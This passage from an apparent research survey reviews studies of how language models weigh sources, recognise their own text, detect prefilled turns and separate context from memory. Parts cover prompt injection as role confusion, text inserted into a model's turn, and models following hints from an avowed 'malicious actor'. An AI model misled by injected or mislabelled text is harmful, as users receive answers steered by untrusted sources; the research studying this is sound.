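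Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested whether trust in a source also affects the choice of ending. They asked 75 native speakers to supply the last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Both reports are secondhand, so a rule based only on the type of source would give them the same ending. Among answers that used either ending, participants chose -DI 68% of the time after trusted sources and 52% after distrusted ones. Turkish speakers therefore seem to use the endings partly to show how strongly they commit to a claim.

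Karakaş and Şimşek then gave 200 such sentences to ten language models, most of them small and adapted to Turkish, under three different instructions. When the models had to fill the gap freely, many answers contained neither ending, and one model never produced a usable answer. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human pattern. It used -DI in 98.5% of its usable answers after trusted sources and 88.9% after distrusted ones, and the difference was similar when the instruction asked for a past tense. In the free version, Orbita used -DI more often after distrusted sources (81.5%) than after trusted ones (67.5%), the opposite of the human pattern. It shifted in the human direction under the other two instructions, but not significantly.

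In the third version the models chose between two finished words. Most shifted slightly in the human direction, but no single model's shift was significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Karakaş and Şimşek also scored -DI as correct after trusted sources and -mIş as correct after distrusted ones, and most models scored close to chance, at 50–58%. These scores need to be read carefully, because the Turkish speakers' own answers would score only about 58% by the same rule. The best model, a Turkish version of Gemma 2, also scored 58%. Its use of -DI fell from 60% after trusted sources to 44% after distrusted ones, a shift as large as the human one. But when asked to write a past-tense word itself, the same model used -DI almost every time, whatever the source. The clearest difference from people is therefore that a model's sensitivity to trust depends on the instructions.

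### Sources with a stated reliability

If a prompt states how often a source is right, researchers can calculate how far its advice ought to move an answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with multiple-choice questions that had four options. The prompt described a predictor that is correct with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, and then said which option it had picked. If that option is correct, the chance of the predictor naming it is r. If another option is correct, the chance is (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the named option should be multiplied by the ratio of these two chances, which changes their logarithm by

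Δ = log(3r / (1 − r)).

With four options, a pick from a predictor that is right 75% of the time should multiply that option's odds by 9, raising its probability from 50% to 90%, for example. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its pick should change nothing. If a predictor is never right, the option it picks can be ruled out.

Guo and colleagues tested two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on 200 questions each, sampling hundreds of answers per question. Each model chose the hinted option 49% of the time when it was not shown the hint.

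| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct direction of change | Qwen 3.5 2B chose the named option | Gemma 4 E2B chose the named option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | Down to zero | 79% | 73% |
| 25% | None | 85% | 72% |
| 75% | Up | 90% | 73% |
| 100% | Up to certainty | 96% | 78% |

Both models chose an option more often when a source with a stated accuracy of 0% hinted at it. They chose an option less often when the prompt said directly that a professor thought it was *not* the answer. A stated accuracy of 0% also implies that the hinted option is wrong, but the model has to work that out.

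Difficulty with percentages can't be the whole explanation, because the models also followed sources described in words. Guo and colleagues attributed hints to a professor, a friend, a dog and "A malicious actor trying to mislead you". The professor's hints shifted the log-odds by an average of 3.9 in Qwen and 3.4 in Gemma, the dog's by 2.4 and 2.1, and the malicious actor's by 0.4 in both. The friend and the dog had nearly the same influence. The models sensibly followed the professor most and the malicious actor least, but the average shift stayed above zero even for the malicious actor. In another test, the hint appeared in a passage retrieved from a question-and-answer page, and a warning not to rely on the passage removed only about half of its effect.

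One possible cause is training that rewards agreement. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny network on an artificial task, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow the useless source, and followed the informative one even more. The experiment shows that such training can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma.

Larger models behave less uniformly. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four of them multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They added a hint that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a certain option, which was always wrong. They then counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the hint switched to that option.

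| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

A model can switch rarely without judging sources well. GPT-5.4 seldom switched, but its rate barely depended on the source's stated reliability, so it may have ignored the hints. Qwen3-32B switched far more often, and its rate depended just as little on stated reliability. Gemma-4-31B responded most to stated reliability, so it was also the most easily misled when the prompt wrongly described a source as reliable. Its switches at 90% may still have been reasonable, since advice from such a source is strong evidence for anyone unsure of the answer.

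The plain label "A subject expert chose option X" caused more switches than the 90% source in all four models, though only slightly more in Gemma-4-31B. Pooled over the models, the expert label caused switches in 41.1% of cases, compared with 12.5% for "most people who saw this question". The models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often a model switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so the lowest rates may be partly noise.

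### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

A model that searches the web ordinarily gets no reliability figures, so it has to judge a page by its address, its style and what it has learned about the site. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this ability in *The SMeL Test*, short for "synthetic media literacy". They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had a model write documents about them in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site and unattributed conspiracy writing. Each document had a matching web address. Because the subjects were invented, a tested model could know about them only from the documents, and it was instructed to disregard untrustworthy ones.

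In the first task, the only relevant document was unreliable, so the right response was to decline to answer. OpenAI's o3 instead repeated the figure from the fan fiction 99.8% of the time, and GPT-4o did the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with error rates between 37% and 71% depending on the source.

The second task paired a good document with a bad one that gave a slightly different figure, such as an annual budget of $11 billion in an encyclopedia and $9.5 billion in a story. When the sources were *Britannica* and fan fiction, o3 was wrong 2.8% of the time, GPT-4o 24.3% and the open model Llama 3.3 70B 33.0%. The difference between o3's results on the two tasks suggests that it can use source quality to choose between rival answers, but seldom declines to answer when its only source is poor.

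In the third task, the models wrote a factual summary from one good and one bad document. o3 did badly again, including material from the fan fiction in 48.7% of its summaries when the other document was from *Britannica*, compared with 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, and the kinds of error they made are more informative.

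According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, every model they tested could say which sources were better when asked directly. Asked about two conflicting news stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro said the Reuters story was more trustworthy, but still answered "I don't know". In another case, it noted early in its reasoning that a document was fan fiction and needed caution. It then used the document to draft a vague sentence about grants, and finally named the fictional grant programme in its summary. This resembles the sleeper effect within a single answer, except that the warning was still in the context. By the standards set out earlier, the source was reportable but only partly used. Models that reason before answering generally did better, perhaps because they write down a judgement of each source that later steps can use.

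The documents differed in style as well as address, so it is less clear which the models were judging by. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into the two articles. Both articles in a pair read like news. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8% on these pairs, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents, and Gemini's was 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. One would expect this increase if the models relied partly on style.

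### The reputation of a news outlet inside a model

The evidence so far comes from what models answer. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked for a source's reputation in the activations. They used vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, and showed them screenshots of news articles. Six neutral articles appeared under the names of eight outlets. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, and Liao and Cao took the difference between the scores it gave to the two words:

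cred = z(Yes) − z(No).

Changing the outlet's name while keeping the article and layout fixed moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from +6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of outlets largely matched that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets (rank correlation 0.88), though with only eight outlets the true agreement could be much weaker. The model placed the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while the website has them the other way round. A logo with no readable name produced a similar ranking. The model must have learned these reputations in training, because the articles didn't supply them. Such a reputation is knowledge about a source, like the fact that Conan Doyle created Sherlock Holmes, not a record of what the model learned from that source.

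Liao and Cao then varied the articles themselves. One version attributed its facts to named people and public records, and the other gave the same facts with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The sensational version still scored as credible on average under a trusted outlet's name (+1.6), and the well-sourced version did not under a distrusted one (−1.0). Overall, the outlet affected the credibility score 1.8 times as much as the content did. The model evidently detected the difference in sourcing, because its answers about whether the article cited specific sources depended on the content and hardly at all on the outlet.

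Liao and Cao describe this as the outlet overriding the evidence. The wording of the main question makes that less alarming, since a person who is asked whether the *New York Times* is a trustworthy news source could reasonably answer without reading the article. But the outlet's influence persisted under four other wordings. The outlet's name outweighed the content in five of the seven models, most strongly in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while a named author or an authority quoted in the text did so in none.

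To find where in the network the reputation takes effect, Liao and Cao first trained a probe to separate trusted from distrusted outlets. It was perfect at every layer, including the first, which showed only that it could recognise the names. They then trained another probe to predict the credibility score of an outlet left out of its training data, and this worked best at layer 19 of 28. Next they gave the model two screenshots of the same article, one with the *Daily Mail*'s name and one with the *National Enquirer*'s, and copied the activation at the final word of the prompt from the first run into the second. Copying had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers, began to change the score at layer 19 and transferred nearly all of the difference in the late layers. Copying in the late layers is bound to do this, because by then the activation at that position mostly determines the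 answer. But the sudden start suggests that the outlet's reputation reaches the final word, where the model forms its answer, around layers 19 to 21. In InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, the effect began at about the same relative depth.

Liao and Cao also changed the score by intervening on the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, to find directions at layer 20 that tracked credibility. Adding the low-credibility direction to the activations for *New York Times* screenshots lowered their score by 3.6, and adding the high-credibility direction to those for the *National Enquirer* raised its score by 1.6. Applying the low-credibility direction only to trusted outlets shrank the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets by 41%, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity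 to the content. The same direction also worked, at 61% of the original strength, on seven outlets that had not been used to find it.

These results show that the direction affects the judgement, but not that it represents reputation alone. Differences in content took effect at the same layers and transferred just as efficiently as differences in outlet. Liao and Cao conclude that both feed into one shared signal of credibility. The signal could also be something more general, such as a leaning towards "Yes" or "No", which would change the score in the same way. By default, the outlet's reputation influenced the model's judgement, but a single sentence telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced that influence by 89%, more than twice as much as the intervention did.

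## The model's own words and other people's words

Unlike a news article that names its outlet, a model's own sentences don't name their author when they reappear in a conversation. The model could recognize them in two ways. Its activations might contain a record of who produced the text, or it might judge by style, which would fail whenever someone else wrote the way the model does. Researchers can distinguish the two by presenting the same text as the work of different authors, or by having one author write in different styles.

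### Word pairs

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* adapted the human test for six open models, four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models. In half of the trials, the model saw two related words and had to repeat the second. In the rest, it saw only the first word and had to come up with a related one. It then had to decide whether the second word had been given to it or was its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

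The researchers set up the task in three ways. The model did everything in a single reply, split the work over four successive turns, or worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about their origin.

In the first two arrangements, every model correctly identified all of its own words, which it could look up in the context. A tendency to answer "mine" also raised these scores. In the four-turn version, Gemma 3 12B was right about all of its own words but only 47.9% of the supplied ones, so it claimed about half of the user's words as its own. Some errors on supplied words began earlier, when a model miscopied the word and wrote a different one, which makes the right answer unclear.

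After the delay, the order reversed. The models were right about 66.4% of the supplied words and 47.6% of their own, an average of 57% where guessing gives 50%. Without feedback, the figures were 76.3% and 38.5%. Much of that gap came from a habit of answering "from outside", which a standard measure can separate from real discrimination:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of its own words that a model called its own, F is the share of supplied words that it called its own, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model calls both kinds of word its own equally often, d′ is zero, whether it does so for nearly all of them or hardly any. Without feedback, most models scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. One version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. People err in the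 same direction on such tasks but stay well above chance.

In half of the runs, the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right. This evened out accuracy on the two kinds of word, at 56.5% for supplied words and 56.7% for the model's own, without raising the average. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95 with 10 pairs, which means it could partly tell the sources apart but gave the answers the wrong way round. Llama 3.3's d′ improved to 2.3, but its wrong answers now tended to have higher confidence ratings than its right ones, because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Across all the models, confidence after the delay was unrelated to accuracy.

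The large effect of delay is odd, because a transcript does not fade the way a memory does. Most of these models may search a long transcript poorly, or part of the transcript may have been missing. The researchers ran the models in a program called Ollama at its default context length, which can be much shorter than a model allows. A conversation that exceeds the limit loses its earliest turns. On either explanation, the experiment measures how well a model looks things up and gives little evidence of a separate record of authorship.

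### Text inserted into the model's turn

Looking up who spoke does not help when someone else has written part of the model's own turn. Many services let a developer write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue, which is called prefilling. A model's activations depend only on the tokens it processes, so a sentence produces the same activations whether the model generated it or a developer typed it. The model therefore has no record of who wrote the sentence and can only judge whether it would have written it at that point.

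In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make this judgement. They collected 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept for each model only those it answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer. In the basic version, the tested model had written the inserted text itself on instruction, so the style was roughly its own. They then asked the model whether all of its earlier text was genuine, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

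The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of inserted texts a model flagged and the share of genuine texts it accepted. Guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 67.6% when the inserted reasoning argued against its usual preference. It never flagged genuine text, so this score means it caught about 35% of the insertions. It caught as few as 9% in the other positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also scored above chance. The other four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing.

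The wording of the question greatly affected the scores. In a separate comparison on inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 72% with the standard question, 86% when the question explained how prefilling works and what clues to look for, and 96% when the model could reason before answering. Asking only whether the model had written every word lowered the score for every kind of insertion.

The reasons Opus gave suggest that it reached 96% largely by noticing how the text was written, rather than by remembering its source. In 97% of the cases where it flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an oddity of structure, mainly a visible "thinking" tag that it rarely writes for casual questions. For inserted openings, it usually cited a voice unlike its own (77%), and often a claim to tastes or sensations that an AI doesn't have (57%). A model's stated reasons can be wrong, but an experiment on style supports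 these. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its arguments. This multiplied the odds that Opus would flag the text by 4.7, and the odds for Haiku by 22.7. Rewording made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, but its odds of flagging a text were 3.7 times as high when the text argued against its usual choice.

Models also often returned to their usual preference without flagging the insertion. Opus did so in 28% of cases where the inserted text was a complete earlier answer. Across the models, detection and this kind of resistance were almost unrelated (r = 0.08), and rewording the text had little consistent effect on resistance. A model that goes back to indie games may simply still favour them, whether or not it recognised the earlier answer as foreign.

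Longer transcripts contained more clues, some of them misleading. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all coding sessions, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of transcripts, the software added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and its answers changed once the researchers removed the tags. A better-controlled test replaced at most one turn and kept the rest of the conversation the same. Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But models almost never remarked on a replaced turn when their only task was to continue the conversation.

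### Recognising a style

Outside a conversation, a text has no speaker tag, so a model can judge who wrote it only from the text itself. Studies of whether models can recognize their own writing this way have had contradictory results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) gave ten models 1,000 samples, 100 from each model. The models struggled to beat chance and tended to credit well-known model families whatever the real source was. Two later studies asked models the easier question of whether a text was machine-written, and found that they were not generally better at detecting their own texts. None of the 15 models in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) scored best on its own output. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), on classical Chinese poetry, the model Doubao Seed-1.6 detected only 16% of its own poems but 37% of those by GPT-4.1. Strict poetic forms probably hide much of a writer's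 style.

Other studies had reported clear self-recognition. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced the disagreement to the design of the tests. They compared up to 21 models and found that typical accuracy was higher when a model chose between two texts than when it judged one alone. Accuracy was also higher when the texts appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the assistant's earlier turns. This effect of placement makes sense if models use the speaker tag, because text in the assistant's turn is tagged as the model's own even when the model didn't write it.

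Much of the apparent self-recognition was a judgement of quality. St. Amand and colleagues also asked models which text was better, in nearly the same words, and the answers closely matched those about authorship, accounting for 61–89% of the variation between models, depending on the type of text. Models therefore did well against weaker writers but fell below chance against stronger ones, whose texts they claimed as their own. After a regression adjusted for the difference in strength, 21 of 23 model configurations still scored above 50% at choosing their own text from a pair in the user's message, 17 of them clearly. Some models therefore do weakly recognise their own text, but raw scores overstate this ability.

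The best evidence that models judge by style comes from an experiment that varied style and authorship separately. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries, then asked it whether it had written them. It claimed its ordinary summaries with a probability of 0.85–0.88, but was about as likely to claim summaries by the version of the model without assistant training. It claimed summaries it had written as a librarian with a probability of 0.89, and those it had written as a pirate with a probability of 0.05. Across 22 such characters, the closer a character was to the ordinary assistant in activation space, the more likely the model was to claim the summaries (r = −0.88 between claims and distance).

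The model almost always denied having written texts it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, even though these are easy for it to predict. Its judgement apparently depends on some knowledge of what the assistant would write, as well as on predictability.

### Surprise and intention

Besides asking a model about authorship, researchers can measure how its predictions change when it reads its own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used entropy,

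H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. They gave Llama 3.1 70B answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models, and its entropy was lowest on its own answers. This was not because Llama's answers are easy for anyone to predict, since each of the five models had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. Before assistant training, Llama showed no such difference. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo-3 32B, it appeared with the first stage of assistant training, at first only for text under the assistant's tag.

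To find out what lowers the entropy, G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and measured the change. A token's surprise is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model had given it. The relation was roughly linear:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

When a token was more surprising than the model's entropy implied, the model became less certain of the next one. The slope a was similar for chats and web pages. The constant β was strongly negative only in chats, so there the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The activations also represent surprise. Steering them towards high surprise raised the entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it.

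A model usually assigns high probability to text of the kind it would write, so this effect requires no record of authorship. It is a form of style recognition based on the probability of every word. By the standards used earlier, the model uses the resemblance between a text and its own writing, because the resemblance changes its predictions, even if the model never reports it.

G. and Lindsey then tested whether a model can report that its answer started with someone else's words. The assistant version of Llama tends to name the same food each time it is asked to "think of a food" and explain what is interesting about it. The researchers began its answer with "Haggis is" and afterwards asked the model whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. In the five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, the probability that it reported a prefill was between 0.56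 and 0.99.

A model stores its computations for each token so that later tokens can use them. The researchers replaced the stored computations for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The probability of reporting a prefill then dropped below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. If the model had instead freely chosen a food, swapping in the haggis question made it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subject areas, though the timing had to suit the area. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict.

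G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored at the question. But the model could reach the right verdict more simply, by checking whether the answer suits the question, without having stored any plan. After the swap, it has in effect read a question about haggis, so only an answer about haggis fits. The experiment does rule out that the verdict rests on surprise. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap in the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict did not change, and the remaining part had the full effect. So the measure that reveals a model's familiarity with its own text is not what the model relies on when asked about that text.

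In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation, adding a direction that represents "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the answer. This time the model often said it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind.

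Lindsey tested this on 50 combinations of sentence and word, with two controls. One control added the direction for an unrelated word, to check that the effect was not due to disturbance alone. The other added the direction for "bread" after the answer, while the model read the question about it, and this did not have a similar effect. The model's verdict must therefore depend on activations from before the answer. It is harder to say whether these activations amount to an intention, because adding "bread" to a sentence may also make the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a natural thing to say.

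The effect appeared only in a range of layers a little past the middle of Opus 4.1. Many of the other Claude models also showed some of it, but less strongly than Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. A better-known figure from the same work comes from a different test, in which Lindsey added a concept to the activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The ordinary Claude models almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

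Critics have questioned what the injected-thought test measures. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated it on two open models. They detected many injections and raised no false alarms, but often named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model reacts to any irregularity and reports it without inspecting its own state. That objection is weaker against the "bread" test, where the intervention had to match the particular word in the answer.

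### Speaker tags

In ordinary use, the software puts a tag at the start of each turn to show whether the text comes from the user, the assistant or another source, so the model does not have to infer who wrote it. Two recent experiments measured how strongly these tags affect a model's activations, and their results seem at first to disagree.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built linear probes for speaker roles. They put each passage of web text under five tags in turn: system instructions, the user, the model's private reasoning, the assistant's answer, and the output of a tool such as a web search. Because the words were identical, the probes could only learn the difference that the tag made. The researchers then applied the probes to a real conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b.

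When the tags were correct, the probe put the average probability that a passage was reasoning at 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. The figure for the model's reasoning was still 83% after the researchers removed all the tags, which the probe was meant to detect. When they put the whole conversation under the user's tag, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. In 200 other conversations across four models, users' messages placed under the tool tag scored 76–88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output. The style of a passage can therefore affect these activations more than its tag does.

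This is strong evidence that style and tag affect the same directions. It doesn't quite establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that a model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role. A probe measures one direction for each role, so other directions could still encode the tag when the probe's output follows style.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, removed style from the comparison altogether. They placed 150 short, neutral descriptions in an assistant, user or system message and compared the activations on the same words. With D for the distance between two versions of a text, they calculated

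R = D(user, system) / ½[D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)].

R is small when the user and system versions resemble each other and the assistant version differs from both. Li and colleagues calculated the same kind of ratio for the user and system roles, and counted a layer as marking the model's own text if the assistant's ratio was the smallest of the three for at least 80% of the test texts. Of 25 open models, 13 had at least one such layer in the last two thirds of their layers. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the user and system versions halved between the start of a message and near its end, but the difference between the assistant and user versions stayed as large, so the mark was more than a brief effect of the role tag.

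The researchers also asked the models who had written the message. Seven of the 25 recognised their own turns, all of them among the 13 with the mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the chance of this would be 0.4%. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 for the others. In the other six models with the mark, the source can be decoded, but the models could not report it when asked.

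Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models, using the same kind of swap that Steele and colleagues used on paintings and beliefs. Replacing the values along eight directions per layer with those from the user version reduced the rate of "you" to 0.07 or less in all six. Adding the assistant's values to a user message made all six models more likely to claim it, though by widely varying amounts. Editing random directions had a much smaller effect than removing the mark. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edit had not damaged their processing in general.

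The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, one message said that its writer had chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the assistant wrote that message, and make a guess if the user wrote it. In the models that could play the game, editing the mark either moved their choice of role in the predicted direction or left it unchanged.

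The mark depends on formatting more in some models than in others. Qwen3.8-27B's format places an empty reasoning block before each assistant message. Without that block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when the model answered directly, and only 9 of its 64 layers still marked the text. When the model could reason first, it still attributed 63% of its own turns to itself. Hiding the two extra tokens in gpt-oss-20b's format had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 0.77 to 0.61. Training also matters, since Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no mark.

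The two experiments are compatible, and both include gpt-oss-20b. The tag was enough for the model to identify its own turn when the text was neutral, but the role probes followed the style when the text had a strong one. Nobody has yet edited Li and colleagues' mark in text whose style contradicts its tag, so we don't know whether the style or the tag would determine the model's answer about authorship.

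The researchers wrote the descriptions in the assistant's turn, but the models still identified them as their own. The mark therefore records whose turn the text is in. As long as the software puts only the model's words in the assistant's turn, the mark also correctly identifies what the model wrote. When a developer prefills an answer, the mark is wrong, and the model can detect the change only from the style or from a poor fit with the rest of the conversation.

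## Answers from the prompt and answers from memory

When someone asks a model who owns Goodreads, the model can take the answer from text in its context or produce it from its weights. Both sources usually give the same company, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers therefore test models on cases where the context gives a different answer from the weights.

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) first asked each model for a fact without suggesting an answer in the prompt. They treated the model's answer as its stored knowledge, even if it was false. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, named Amazon as the owner of Goodreads. The researchers then picked a company to which the model assigned a very low probability as the owner and built the prompt "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". Phi-1.5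 still completed it with "Amazon", so they labeled this example "memory". Llama3-8B was given a prompt stating that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has its headquarters in Lyon and repeated "Lyon", so they labeled that example "prompt". They discarded answers that matched neither source.

Asking for the fact first matters because a model that follows the prompt may have no stored answer that conflicts with it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on similar conflicts and found that several of the smaller ones could not name the author of any book in the test without help, so their answers from the prompt did not show a preference for it over memory. Wording also strongly affects which answer a model gives. In Qwen3-14B, starting the query with "Of course" instead of using a question-and-answer format changed the share of memory answers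 by 95 percentage points.

Tighidet and colleagues trained linear probes on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters to predict, before the answer appeared, whether it would come from the prompt or from memory. They trained the probes on some kinds of fact, such as geography, and tested them on others, such as company ownership. The best probe used activations from a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B at the end of the query and was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was early evidence that mid-layer activations indicate which source a model is about to use, although in some cases accuracy varied considerably with the random choice of training prompts.

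Such a probe might be detecting something about the conflict. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) found that a probe on Llama3-8B could detect with about 90% accuracy whether a passage contradicted what the model had memorised. That probe worked best at layer 14, while one predicting which answer the model would give worked best at layer 16. All of Tighidet and colleagues' prompts contained a conflict, so its presence alone can't explain their result. But their probe could be detecting how strongly the false statement contradicted the model's memory, which wouldn't identify an answer's source when the prompt and memory agree. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that conflicts are rare in the text that real search systems retrieve.

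### A probe trained without conflicts

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided conflicts by giving the model only one usable source at a time. They started from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked up to three names from each passage. If a passage about *Frankenstein* mentioned Mary Shelley, for example, they tested whether the model could supply her name in three ways: in a dialogue where one speaker has forgotten it, in answer to a plain question, and as the next words of the passage when it was cut off just before the name. They counted the name as known if the model succeeded at least once.

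If the model under study could recall a name, another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model under study had to answer from memory. If it couldn't recall the name, GPT-4o-mini left it in and removed a different one, so the model had to take the answer from the passage. Both kinds of passage ended with a cue such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". The resulting dataset, which Brink and colleagues call AttriWiki, has between 24,000 and 27,000 labelled examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

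Their main probe combines all the layers:

h̄ = Σₗ αₗhₗ,  p = σ(w·h̄ + b).

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, the weights αₗ add up to 1, and σ turns the result into a probability p that the answer came from memory. Training sets the layer weights together with w and b. At the first token of the answer, the largest weight was on layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. A probe on the last layer alone had a macro-F1 score of about 0.84, compared with 0.91–0.92 for the combined probe. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives both kinds of answer equal weight.

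| Model | Word counts only | Probe at first token of answer | Probe at last token of name | Same design on conflict prompts (first token) | Tighidet and colleagues' probe on conflict prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The first column shows how well a classifier performed using the words of the passages, without access to the model. The classifier beat chance because passages about well-known names differ slightly in vocabulary from passages about obscure ones, but it did much worse than the probe.

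Without further training, the probe was also 92–99.6% accurate on two sets of ordinary questions, SQuAD and WebQuestions. SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer, and the test included only questions that the model could not answer without it. WebQuestions supplies no passage. The accuracy is therefore less impressive than it looks, since a probe that detected only whether the prompt contained a passage would have scored perfectly.

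The conflict prompts were a harder test. The probe's training data contained no conflicts, yet it beat Tighidet and colleagues' probe on all three models. But its performance was uneven. On Mistral, it scored 0.84 for geography and only 0.37 for facts about companies and their products, which were almost absent from its training data.

### Conflict, copying or confidence

AttriWiki removes the conflict but leaves other differences between the two groups. In every memory example, the model knows the name and the passage doesn't contain it, while in every prompt example the name is in the passage and unknown to the model. A probe could tell the groups apart by either property without detecting where the answer came from. Brink and colleagues ran three controls on SQuAD questions to separate the effects of these properties.

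On questions that the model could answer from memory, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory when the passage was irrelevant, and 87.1% to the prompt when the passage also gave the answer. The probe was therefore detecting more than whether the prompt contained a passage or whether the model had stored the fact.

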